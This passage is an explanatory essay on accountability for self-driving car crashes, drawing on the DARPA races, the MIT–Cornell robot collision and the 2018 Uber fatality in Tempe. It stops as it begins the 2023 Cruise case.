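# Who answers for a self-driving car's decisions when the people who programmed it are absent

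## What does it mean for the programmer to be absent when a car causes harm?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. Software first drove cars long distances in robot races held between 2004 and 2007 by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Companies now sell rides in taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When such a car injures someone, the people whose choices shaped its behaviour are usually elsewhere, and made those choices months or years earlier. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about who should answer for the harm, partly because "answer for" can mean several things.

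In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi is carrying one passenger down a city street at 30 miles an hour when a man steps out from between two parked vans. The driving system detects him at once, but it brakes hard only when it estimates a probability above 0.8 that a person will enter the lane. An engineer who has since left the company chose that threshold three years earlier, because at 0.6 the test cars kept braking hard for people who were only waiting at the kerb. The estimate reaches 0.8 half a second after it reaches 0.6, and in that time the taxi travels nearly seven metres. It hits the man and breaks his hip.

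Accountability means being obliged to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear consequences for it. Here, someone would have to tell the man or a regulator why the figure was 0.8. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of praise or blame, and liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to undergo punishment. It is easy to have one of these without another. If the engineer weighed the evidence carefully, she might be blameless even though the company owes the man money. The company might also pay him and never tell anyone why it kept 0.8, so there would be liability but little accountability. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, cites the anthropologist Webb Keane's view that an accountable machine must be able to respond when someone asks it "why?". The taxi would do badly on that test, because its logs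 could show that the estimate crossed 0.8 late but not why anyone thought 0.8 was acceptable.

Several parties could have a part in a case like this:

- The developer is the company that builds the driving system and decides when it is ready for use.
- The makers are the individual people at the developer (programmers, engineers, managers) whose choices shaped the system.
- The fleet operator runs the taxis from day to day, and may or may not be the same company as the developer.
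- A safety driver sits in a test vehicle and takes over when the driving system fails. The invented taxi has none.
- A remote assistant works at a distant site and answers a driverless car's questions without steering it.
- The user rides in the vehicle or has switched the driving system on.
- A bystander is someone outside the vehicle who did not choose to deal with it, like the man with the broken hip.

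Even "the engineer" is a simplification. *Self-Driving Cars* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2017) distinguishes the designer, who has a say in the higher-level decisions, from the coder, who mostly implements the designer's specifications. In the taxi company, a coder may have typed the 0.8, a designer may have decided that a single number should govern hard braking, and a manager may have asked for fewer complaints about sudden stops. The difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people each contributed a small part is called the problem of many hands.

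### Supervised cars and driverless cars

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary, sorting driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The difference that matters for who answers for a crash is whether a human has to watch the road. At Levels 1 and 2 the system helps with steering, speed or both, and the person in the driver's seat "must constantly supervise", according to a public chart from SAE International (2021). Level 3 falls in between, because the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to supervise, because the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself when something goes wrong. A Level 4 system, like the one in the invented taxi, does this within set limits, while a Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could.

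The manufacturer assigns a car's level based on what it intended the car to do, and SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could verify the level conclusively. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car therefore keeps the role of standby driver, and a Level 4 test car remains Level 4 even with a safety driver on board. The company's description of its product thus largely determines who, on paper, had the job of watching the road, but it does not determine who is liable. The standard imposes no requirements, and it includes a caution that "driver" and "operator" may mean something different in law.

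SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous". It says even the most advanced systems are not self-governing, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. If that is right, some of what looks like the car's own decision belongs to people who worked on it earlier.

### Where the makers' choices sit

A design decision is a choice fixed before the trip that shapes what the car does on the road. The 0.8 is the simplest kind, a threshold someone wrote into the code by hand. Anyone with access to the code can find it, perhaps with a note explaining the choice.

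Learned models are harder to inspect because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. Engineers feed a program a large set of recorded examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs score well against a target. The makers choose the examples and the target. If the recordings contain thousands of adults on foot but only a handful of people in wheelchairs at night, the model may recognise a wheelchair user late, though no one decided that it should. If the target penalises jerky braking, the model may learn to brake later than a cautious driver would, and no line of code will show the number that sets the delay.

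The makers also decide where and when the car may drive, limits that engineers call the operational design domain. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another is a highway system that needs clearly visible lane lines but continues for a brief period when they fade, and somebody has to choose how long that period lasts. If the developer had capped the taxi's speed on streets lined with parked vans, the 0.8 might have done no harm.

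Some design decisions never appear in the software, such as a manager's decisions about how many cars each remote assistant covers and how long the shifts last. In another of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. (The assistant only advises; someone who steers or brakes from a distance in real time counts as a remote driver.) An assistant who covers too many cars may mistake some other object for a bag and give the same instruction.

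A programmer's absence matters less when the developer can update the software across its whole fleet. The developer may have made the relevant choice three years before a crash or three days before it, and each update is a chance to reconsider. If the taxi company shipped forty releases after the engineer left, then each time someone still at the company approved a car that waited for 0.8, so her departure explains much less than it first seemed to.

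The decision to release an update carries risks for other people. In October 2015, within days of Tesla releasing an early Autopilot feature, MIT historian and engineer David Mindell gave a talk at Google in which he objected to beta testing on users driving 90 miles an hour on the highway. He thought the problem was more with testing and release policy than with Tesla's approach to automating the car.

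### Absent in time, in place and in knowledge

The engineer is absent from the crash in time, in place, and in knowledge of the particular case. She made her decision three years before the crash and was not on the street. She knew that people step out from between parked vans, but she knew nothing about this man or this van.

Other parties combine these kinds of absence differently. A remote assistant is working when the crash happens, but in another building. The manager who approved the software release did so only last week, but knows no more about the man than the engineer did. The passenger is in the car and may have seen the man before it braked, but has no pedal to press. With a privately owned car, the user can be absent too. In UVA Today's *Who's responsible when AI makes mistakes?*, the philosopher David Danks asks who is liable when the car crashes without its owner inside.

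An ordinary human driver is present in all of these ways. One person sees the pedestrian, decides what to do, brakes or fails to brake, and can give some explanation afterwards. Most habits of assigning blame on the road developed with that person in mind, which may be why the driverless case feels so strange.

Distance in time and place does little to excuse anyone. If a man digs a pit across a footpath at noon and somebody breaks a leg in it at midnight, he is responsible wherever he is by then, even if he had no idea who would come along. He would have a better excuse if he could not have known that anyone used the path. So not knowing about the particular case, which is true of every maker of every product, matters much less than being unable to foresee that kind of case.

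Automatic lifts raised the problem of absent makers before self-driving cars did. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility*, an essay mainly about automated decisions in public institutions, recalls that human operators worked lift doors and levers about a hundred years ago. When automatic lifts replaced them, liability shifted to the manufacturer for faulty design, the building's owner for poor maintenance, or the passenger for misuse. The essay's author knows of no one who complained of a gap in responsibility, and concludes that driverless machines need not create one either.

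The comparison with lifts is a good guide to where to look, but a weaker one to what the makers could have known. A lift runs in a shaft, and its designers can list nearly everything it will meet. Ordinary car parts are closer to lifts in this respect than to driving systems. Borenstein and colleagues observe that well-known car safety cases, such as the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, General Motors' ignition switch and Takata's airbags, concerned one component or a related set, often with a known fault. A self-driving car is a whole system with an estimated 100 million lines of code, about ten times as many as a fighter jet by the figures they cite, and it has to cope with whatever it meets on the street. Its makers are no more absent than an airbag's makers, but they have a harder time foreseeing what their product will do.

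### Mindell's argument that the makers never quite leave

Mindell (2015), in *Our Robots, Ourselves*, argues that automation changes the kind of human involvement and where it occurs, but never eliminates it. His opening example is Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice clogged the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. According to Mindell, the computers could have kept the plane flying without that information, but their programmers had written a rule that handed control to the pilots instead. The pilots, surprised at night and at high altitude, lost control after about a minute, and more than two hundred people died. Mindell writes that anyone operating a machine is dealing with "designers and programmers who are still present inside it", perhaps through work they did many years before.

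Mindell would ask where the people are, which people they are, what they are doing and when, rather than whether a machine is autonomous. These are good questions to ask about the taxi because they direct attention from the empty driver's seat to the engineer, whoever approved the later releases, and the remote assistants.

But "present inside it" is a figure of speech. The programmers' rule was on board flight 447, but the programmers themselves weren't there to notice that the crew was confused. Mindell's argument gives good reason to think that human choices lie behind what an automated machine does. It doesn't establish that the people who made those choices were at fault, or that anyone can get an answer from them. Learned models further weaken the connection between programmers and what the machine does. Mindell grants that software may do things no one could have predicted, and adds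 that it still acts within constraints its creators imposed. That is true, but setting those constraints connects the creators less closely to a crash than choosing the machine's actions would.

Mindell also drew the practical conclusion that driverless cars were a mistake. He said at Google that a car without a stop button implies that other people had understood driving completely "in some prior space and time". In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, he said that even minute flaws, multiplied across all the cars on the road, would kill thousands of people. A developer can reply that it never needed to understand driving completely, only to build a car that crashes less often than human drivers do and stops when its confidence is low.

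Mindell expected fully driverless vehicles in niches such as theme parks and college campuses, and MIT News reported his prediction that the fully driverless model would not be the most successful. That forecast has held up poorly, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities. But remote assistants support those taxis, which fits his broader claim rather well.

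### The argument that no one answers

The worry about absent programmers can be set out as an argument:

1. What a driverless car does in a crash follows from design decisions that its makers took at another time and in another place.
2. The people at the scene neither took those decisions nor had the means to override them in time.
3. A person answers for a harm only if that person controlled the decision behind it and could have foreseen harm of that kind.
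4. No individual maker meets both conditions, because each controlled only a fragment of the decision and none could foresee what the fragments would do together in traffic.
5. The driving system cannot answer, because it does not understand reasons and has nothing to lose.
6. A company answers only if some individual inside it does.
7. So no one answers.

The conclusion, read as a claim about blame, describes what the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004 called a responsibility gap, where nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility for what the machine did. An accountability gap is broader. It exists when someone suffers harm and there is no way to make any person or body answer for the decision that led to it. AI Futures separates a true gap from the more common problem of working out which of several people was at fault. If the developer's records show who approved the 0.8, and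 a court can order the company to produce them, there is no gap, even though the injured man faces a long search.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which looks false for the invented taxi. Anyone who raises a braking threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 knows that the car will sometimes brake later, and the man was hurt because it braked late. Borenstein and colleagues apply a rule, written by a group of computing professionals, engineers and ethicists, that people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact share moral responsibility for its foreseeable effects. They admit that what a designer can reasonably be expected to foresee is still disputed. The premise is more believable for the learned model that recognises a wheelchair user late, although somebody still chose the recordings it learned from.

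Premise 3 may be right about blame, but it is wrong about liability wherever product law makes sellers pay regardless of fault, as some of the legal theories that Ethics Unwrapped mentions do. It is also doubtful as a claim about accountability, since a manager who inherited the 0.8 can explain why the company kept it. The same product law counts against premise 6, because a company can owe damages even if nobody names the individual who erred.

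Premise 2 fits a Level 4 taxi but not a Level 2 car, where a human had a duty to supervise, whether or not they could really have stepped in. Premise 5 is easier to defend, at least for present machines. Danks raises the idea of giving algorithms a form of legal personhood so that they could carry insurance or hold property for a court to seize. That would give the man something to collect from, but he would still have nobody to tell him why the figure was 0.8.

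The argument also works only if its list of who might be answerable is complete. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Jana Schaich Borg and her co-authors, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, included the state officials who had allowed the tests among those who might be answerable. If such officials can be answerable for what the cars do, the conclusion does not follow even when all six premises are true.

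## What did the DARPA races show about software running without its makers?

Between 2004 and 2007, DARPA held three races for vehicles with nobody on board. The engineers had no control over the driving after the start, so the races were an early trial of software acting on choices people made beforehand. The teams published a lot afterwards, including a joint account of a collision between two of the robots.

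The races had a military purpose. Congress had set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains that the agency saw a prize as the quickest and cheapest way to bring new people to the problem. Tony Tether, DARPA's director, did not expect a vehicle ready for mass production. According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, the aim was to energise engineers.

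### The three races

The first race, on 13 March 2004, offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen teams qualified and two withdrew before the start. Four vehicles failed in the start area or while leaving it, one by circling the wrong way. Another left the route after three-quarters of a mile and sat for 90 minutes while its sensors searched for the way back. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest, getting stuck on a bank after 7.4 miles.

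DARPA doubled the prize and tried again on 8 October 2005 with a 132-mile desert course. Twenty-three vehicles started and five finished, four of them within ten hours. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) lists Stanford University's Stanley first, in about six hours and 53 minutes, with Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm and H1ghlander second and third.

The third race, the Urban Challenge, took place on 3 November 2007 on the streets of a disused air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven robots started. To finish, each had to drive 60 miles under the California traffic code, alongside the other robots and human drivers in Ford Tauruses. DARPA (2006) had announced the task as a set of simulated military supply missions. Six robots finished, according to DARPA (2014). Carnegie Mellon's team won the $2 million first prize, and MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) lists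 Stanford second and Virginia Tech third.

The 2005 rules required "fully autonomous behavior and operation at all times", because a vehicle that someone could steer from a distance would have proved little about autonomy. DARPA barred teams from the area around the route from late July and gave them the route itself two hours before the start, so nobody could rehearse it. Before the race began, teams had to build in everything they wanted their vehicles to do on the course.

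### What Stanley's makers settled in advance

Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, write that in the race "all driving decisions were made by Stanley's computers". By their own account, though, people had already decided a great deal. At about ten past four on race morning, the team received a file of 2,935 points along the route, with the width of the permitted corridor, from 3 to 30 metres, and speed limits from 5 to 50 miles an hour. DARPA had chosen those limits, partly to protect the land and partly to protect the staff who would be driving behind the robots. Stanford's software spent about 20 seconds smoothing the corners and calculating a speed for each stretch, using a cap on sideways acceleration that the team had picked.

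Those precalculated speeds governed 68.2% of the course. On the other 31.8%, Stanley slowed down because of something its sensors detected, most often rough or steep ground.

Steering depended far more on conditions at the moment. On Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain descent near the end, Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre, and the Stanford team suspects that driving 66 centimetres further left would have been fatal in many places. The team had chosen the procedure the car used to find that line, but not the line itself. The most important part of the procedure was the obstacle detector.

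Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres. This rule was very sensitive to errors in measuring the car's tilt. At 30 metres, an error of half a degree shifts a point up or down by about 26 centimetres, so the software could mark flat road as an obstacle. In the team's test data, the rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacle, and these false obstacles could make the car steer off the road. Better tilt sensors cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

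The team noticed that the errors grew with the time between the two laser readings, so they replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic one:

- Call the height threshold δ and the required probability α.
- The software treats the measured height difference as uncertain, with a variance that grows in proportion to the time between the two readings.
- It marks an obstacle only if the probability that the difference exceeds δ is greater than α.

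A large difference in height between two readings is strong evidence of a rock if the readings were simultaneous, but weaker if they were taken some time apart.

The team still had to choose δ, α and the sizes of the errors, and it based them on human driving. The team told a driver to cross only clear ground, then labelled the strip the car had covered as drivable and strips at a fixed distance on either side as obstacles. A program adjusted one number at a time and kept each change that made the detector's output match the labels more closely. On separate test data, false alarms fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of the side strips that the detector marked as obstacle barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%.

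The driver had crossed the ground labelled drivable, so any alarm there was false. But most of the ground in the side strips was empty, flat desert, and the "obstacle" labels were often wrong, as Thrun and colleagues acknowledge. The 22% therefore isn't a detection rate, and the labels gave a much better measure of false alarms than of missed rocks. Although the makers didn't pick the final numbers by hand, they chose the driver's instructions, the distance to the side strips and the score that the program optimized.

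Stanley's team made other assumptions about the desert. The path planner treated unmapped ground as drivable so that the car would not swerve around puddles. The team also left the radar switched off for the race. It had worked well in tests at spotting large objects such as abandoned vehicles, but its software kept causing trouble on one computer, and the team judged that large obstacles were unlikely on the fast stretches. Both choices were reasonable for an empty road on one October day, but either could be disastrous on a city street. The team acknowledged that Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

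In December 2004, a human had to intervene about once a mile during Stanley's testing. By July 2005 it was once in 20 miles, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event needed no intervention and gave the makers no warning of what would go wrong in the race. In the race, the stream of laser data stalled 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds. The readings got the wrong time stamps, and phantom obstacles appeared on the map. In four cases Stanley swerved noticeably, once up onto a bank and once on an open lake bed with nothing to avoid. It lost only a little time, but the swerves might have caused a collision if a car had been coming the other way.

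### Two breakdowns, one of them a mystery for twelve years

Princeton University's car, Prospect Eleven, stopped after 9.6 miles of the 2005 race when its steering became unstable. Princeton PAVE's *2005 Grand Challenge* explains that a programming error was the cause. The code that tracked obstacles failed to delete all its references to those the car had already passed, and once thousands had accumulated, the computers could not keep up. The error had no visible effect until the car had driven for miles, with nobody on board to fix it. But the car's makers found the bug and could explain exactly what it did.

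Carnegie Mellon's H1ghlander, a modified Humvee, was the favourite to win. It pulled away from Stanley for about two hours, then began to lose power on climbs and never reached its top speed. It lost more than 40 minutes as a result, and Stanley won the race by 11 minutes. William "Red" Whittaker, the team's leader, immediately suspected the engine but did not expect to know until the Monday, according to Duke Chronicle's *Pratt grads employ design skills robotics challenge* (2005).

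After Monday, the team still did not know why the engine had underperformed. IEEE Spectrum's *Carnegie Mellon Solves 12-Year-Old DARPA Grand Challenge Mystery* reprints the team's logs from that week, in which the engineers could see that the software had commanded more than 20 miles an hour and that the engine had not delivered it, even downhill. The fuel, the oil and the electrical system were all fine. In 2008 Koshzow, writing in Carnegie Mellon's magazine, attributed the loss to a problematic fuel line.

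The team found the answer by accident in 2017, when the university took H1ghlander out of storage for a reunion. Spencer Spiker, who had led the team's operations, was cleaning the running engine when he leaned his knee against a filter between the engine's control module and its fuel injectors, and the engine began to die. Several team members think a rollover in a test three weeks before the race damaged the filter, although nobody can now confirm that. Whittaker showed the filter to Chris Urmson, who had worked on the car's perception software, and told him he was "off the hook."

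The H1ghlander story is weaker evidence about software than it sounds, because the faulty part belonged to a 1986 Hummer and could have failed with a person driving. In these two cases the software fault was easier to explain, because code stays the same when someone looks at it again, while a bad electrical contact may work normally until someone leans on it. But the absence of a driver did matter in one way, because nobody was in the seat to feel engine trouble during the 132 miles to the finish line. According to the logs, the first indication of trouble came when a person drove H1ghlander the 50 yards from there to the inspection area, and the engine ran very rough and almost died several times.

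The logs recorded H1ghlander's actions in great detail, but not the reason for them. An engineer who has to answer for a crash could likewise have every speed and command on file and still be unable to explain why it happened.

### How Talos and Skynet collided

About four and a half hours into the 2007 race, MIT's robot Talos, a Land Rover, and Cornell University's Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe, ran into each other at walking pace. Both came away with minor scrapes and finished the course. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, combined the records of both vehicles to reconstruct the event:

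1. Skynet reached a junction first. It pulled out about two car lengths, stopped, reversed, moved forward and stopped again.
2. Talos was waiting behind the DARPA vehicle that followed Skynet. Its software found room on the left, and it drove past that vehicle to the stop line.
3. Talos checked for traffic from the left, found none, and pulled out to pass Skynet.
4. With Talos alongside, Skynet moved forward.
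5. Talos turned right, across the front of Skynet, to get into its lane. Its software ran out of safe paths 0.55 seconds before contact and began an emergency stop, which came too late.

Skynet hesitated because of how Cornell's software drew lanes. It joined the points in DARPA's route file with straight edges, which worked on straight roads and gentle curves but cut off part of the lane in a sharp turn. Concrete barriers took up much of the remaining space, so small variations in the laser data were enough to make the path appear closed, and the car braked. Then a phantom obstacle appeared for about two seconds, and the software classified the road as blocked and reversed the car.

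After that, Skynet worked through a recovery routine that disregarded first small obstacles and then the lane boundaries. Cornell had ruled out a second reverse because the car might have shuttled back and forth forever. So Skynet stood in the junction until another small variation in the data reopened the path, just as Talos pulled out to pass. Skynet's planning software did not account for Talos, because Talos was outside the lane as drawn and not in front of Skynet.

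The software in MIT's car, Talos, counted an object as moving only if it was going faster than 3 metres a second. With a lower threshold, walls and barriers would have appeared to move whenever Talos drove past them and its viewing angle changed. Skynet was moving at about 1.5 metres a second, so the software treated it as a group of fixed objects and did not predict where it would go.

MIT had once tried to have the software recognise vehicles as vehicles. The team gave that up after a trial in June 2007, when sensor noise made the software briefly lose track of a waiting car and count it as a new arrival, so Talos drove off out of turn. Talos made the sharp turn to the right because the team had tuned it to get into its lane quickly for a qualifying test with heavy oncoming traffic, whereas the road at the junction was one-way. A bug also made the lane 3 metres too wide on the left, and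 without that bug Talos would have stayed in the queue.

Neither team's choices alone would have caused this collision. Talos would have got past if Skynet had stayed still, and would have given way if Skynet had been moving faster than 3 metres a second. Skynet's recovery routine ran ten times that day, and MIT's speed threshold worked well enough for hours among walls, barriers and parked cars. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the crash came from "confounding assumptions" in the two designs and that, apart from the bug, the causes reflected hard trade-offs.

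That is mostly convincing, but it may understate the role of MIT's threshold a little. About an hour and a half earlier, Talos had collided with another robot, Caroline, which was also creeping forward and which the software had also treated as a fixed object. So a slow vehicle in the wrong place was enough to expose the weakness, even without Cornell's particular design. MIT's engineers also knew that their software might represent a vehicle as a set of stationary objects, since they had written other parts of the system to allow for it. Although they could hardly have foreseen Skynet's routine of stopping and reversing, they could foresee that Talos would sometimes misjudge a slow car, which is closer to the kind of foresight that matters for responsibility. A person who had just hit one slow car would probably have been warier of the next, but Talos arrived at the junction with the same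 threshold.

The explanation was possible because both vehicles kept full logs and both teams were willing to compare them. Spectators saw only that Skynet was driving erratically. With only Talos's log, the teams would have seen a fixed object suddenly move, and with only Skynet's, they would have seen a car come in from outside the lane. MIT also put its logs and viewing software on a public website. Besides describing what happened, the teams gave their reasons for each choice, which are much of what an injured person would want to know.

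They did this freely, though. Nobody was suing them, the damage was trivial, and academics gain from publishing an interesting failure. A company facing a claim has reasons to say less, and whether the law can make it keep and hand over such records is a separate question. The Stanford, MIT and Cornell teams were also writing about how to build these vehicles, not who should answer for them, so any lesson about accountability is inferred from the engineering record.

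### Who stood in for the makers

An April 2003 version of DARPA's *Rules* for the first race made the agency responsible for operating each vehicle from the start line to the finish. DARPA's own people took over the safety vehicles and the emergency-stop system from the teams, and the agency did not specifically require the teams to carry general liability insurance. It was clear who was in charge while the robots were moving, but this doesn't tell us who would have paid if one had injured someone, because being responsible for a vehicle's operation is different from accepting liability for its software.

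The 2005 DARPA race took a lot of people to run. DARPA used more than 200 staff in the final two weeks, 30 pickup trucks as control vehicles, and a 40-person operations centre. A crew followed each robot, carrying a radio switch that could stop it. DARPA puts the cost at about $7.8 million on top of the prize.

These officials made some of the driving decisions too. They paused Stanley twice, for a total of nine minutes and 20 seconds, because it was getting close to H1ghlander. Later they paused H1ghlander so that Stanley could go round it as a stationary obstacle. DARPA had removed one of the harder parts of driving, overtaking a moving vehicle, from the race. In 2007 the person in each chase vehicle could pause a robot or, in extreme cases, shut off its engine.

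The stop switch offered limited protection because a pause could come too late. When H1ghlander rolled over in testing, its team was following in a chase car but had lost sight of it in the dust. One of them hit the pause button as soon as the display showed a problem, but it was too late. In the collision between Talos and Skynet, DARPA's pause reached Talos 0.4 seconds before the vehicles touched.

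In 2007, officials nearly caused a crash by pausing a robot called Knight Rider just after it had moved into the right-hand lane. They expected a robot called Ben to pass it on the left, but Ben had already started to move right, so they had to pause Ben as well. The officials did not know what Ben's software was about to do, and the software had no information about their intentions.

The other people on the course adapted to the robots. One chase driver drove over the kerb rather than pass in front of Skynet, even though Skynet was paused. The Taurus drivers were unnerved at having nobody to make eye contact with, so they began watching the robots' front wheels to guess where the cars were going.

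The drivers had all taken a job that involved driving near robots. A pedestrian on a public street has taken no such job, and may not know that an approaching car is driverless until it is very near. The race vehicles also carried no passengers. DARPA wrote the route file, set the speed limits, kept the public away and held the stop switch. In 2005 it halted one slow robot at sunset because the crew following it could not do so safely in the dark. For a driverless taxi, different bodies do these jobs, if anyone does them at all. No truck follows the taxi with a stop switch, and today's remote assistants, who work from another building, mostly respond when its software requests help.

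### From the races to the companies

The people who had built the robots soon went to work on cars for public roads. Google hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, to start its self-driving car project, and Urmson from Carnegie Mellon to lead the engineering. Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017), by the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton, says that Carnegie Mellon was the main source of Uber's first team. Anthony Levandowski had entered a motorcycle in the races, but it fell over two seconds after he let go because he had forgotten to switch on its stabiliser. He became a leader of Google's project and later moved to Uber. Urmson ran Google's programme for seven years and then started his own company, Aurora.

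These engineers knew from experience that a vehicle could fail for reasons nobody had thought of. DARPA had provided a closed course and a stop switch at the races, but on public roads their employers had to find some other protection. Templeton thinks a self-driving system is too complex for anyone to prove it correct, so its makers should protect against failures by assuming that every part will fail and testing how the rest of the car responds.

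The car doesn't have to cope perfectly with a failed sensor. Suppose it normally has one incident per million miles, and the failure makes it a hundred times more dangerous. Driving a quarter of a mile to get off the road would then carry the same risk as 25 miles of normal driving.

Templeton suggests that the early prototypes lacked this kind of resilience, but Stanley had some of it. Its software restarted parts that had crashed and cut its top speed to 10 miles an hour when it lost its GPS signal. Faults that the software does not detect are a harder problem for his argument. Stanley could slow down when it lost GPS because its makers had programmed it to detect the loss. When the lasers stalled, the software put the phantom obstacles on the same map as the real ones, and Stanley swerved around them.

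## How do earlier design decisions reach people who had no part in them?

By 2018 companies were testing driving systems on ordinary streets. Investigators, courts and the companies have since documented four cases well enough to trace a design decision, at least partly, to the people it hurt or endangered. One of the cars was a test vehicle with a safety driver, one was a privately owned Tesla, and two were driverless taxis. In all four, the people at risk were outside the car.

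### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crossing

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, just before ten at night on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and one employee sat in the driver's seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents and does not assign fault.

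Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from a goal assigned to that type of object. For instance, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a marked crossing. It could still detect from a person's movements that they were crossing, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software restarted its prediction without using the object's earlier positions.

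The car was doing about 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its sensors first picked Herzberg up. Counting back from the impact, the log shows the following:

- **5.6 seconds:** The radar detected her. The software classified her as a vehicle that was not in the car's path.
- **5.2 seconds:** The lidar, a laser sensor, registered an unknown object. With no history to use, the software treated it as stationary.
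- **4.2 to 2.7 seconds:** The classification switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other". When "vehicle" lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. After each switch it treated her as stationary again.
- **2.6 seconds:** The software classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane.
- **1.5 seconds:** She was an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer around her.
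- **1.2 seconds:** She was a bicycle, directly in the car's path. It was too late to steer around her, so the software registered an emergency and began a one-second wait.
- **0.2 seconds:** The wait ended. The software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.
- **0.02 seconds:** The operator turned the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The sensors had located her for more than four seconds before the software placed her even partly in the car's way.

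Uber had chosen the one-second wait, which it called action suppression. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second the software could check that the hazard was real, or the operator could take over, but she got no alert when it began. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The engineer who set the invented taxi's threshold at 0.8 had much the same worry.

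After the wait, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would just make the impact less severe. By rough arithmetic from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the wait began. At the braking rate Tempe police estimated for the Volvo on that road, it could have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. Brakes take a moment to do that, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

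The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's design turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies explained that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and that the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Those figures are probably a little flattering, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had removed both technical obstacles by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

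Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record notable events on a laptop. It then cut the crew to one person. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change let it run more test cars. The operator in Tempe, whom prosecutors later charged over the death, had started her training in the second operator's seat.

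The operator's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least soften the impact. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and a colleague in the next seat would have been in a good position to notice. Uber had a camera pointing at her, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked hers.

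Herzberg could have used the crossing 380 feet to the north or waited for the car to pass. Arizona law required her to give way, signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to the crossing, and she could have seen the headlights from 350 feet away. The NTSB thought methamphetamine might have affected her judgement. But the brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path, and the city replaced it with rocks after she died. She may also have assumed the car would slow down for her, as drivers often do. She could not have known how its software handled people crossing there, or that the person at the wheel was looking at a phone.

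Uber knew that people crossed roads like this one. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they regularly met jaywalkers. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, but its path-prediction software did not account for jaywalking.

The NTSB gives Uber's reasons for the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system and the staffing cut, but it attributes these decisions to the Advanced Technologies Group as a whole. It dates the staffing cut to September and October 2017. It doesn't say who decided how the software should treat pedestrians away from crossings, or when. The group had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations was supposed to do that job as well.

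### San Francisco, 2023: a manoeuvre for the wrong kind of collision

The Uber car failed to predict where a pedestrian was going. A driverless taxi in San Francisco tracked a pedestrian correctly but, after hitting her, carried out a manoeuvre meant for a different kind of crash.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the taxi's path. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the technical causes.

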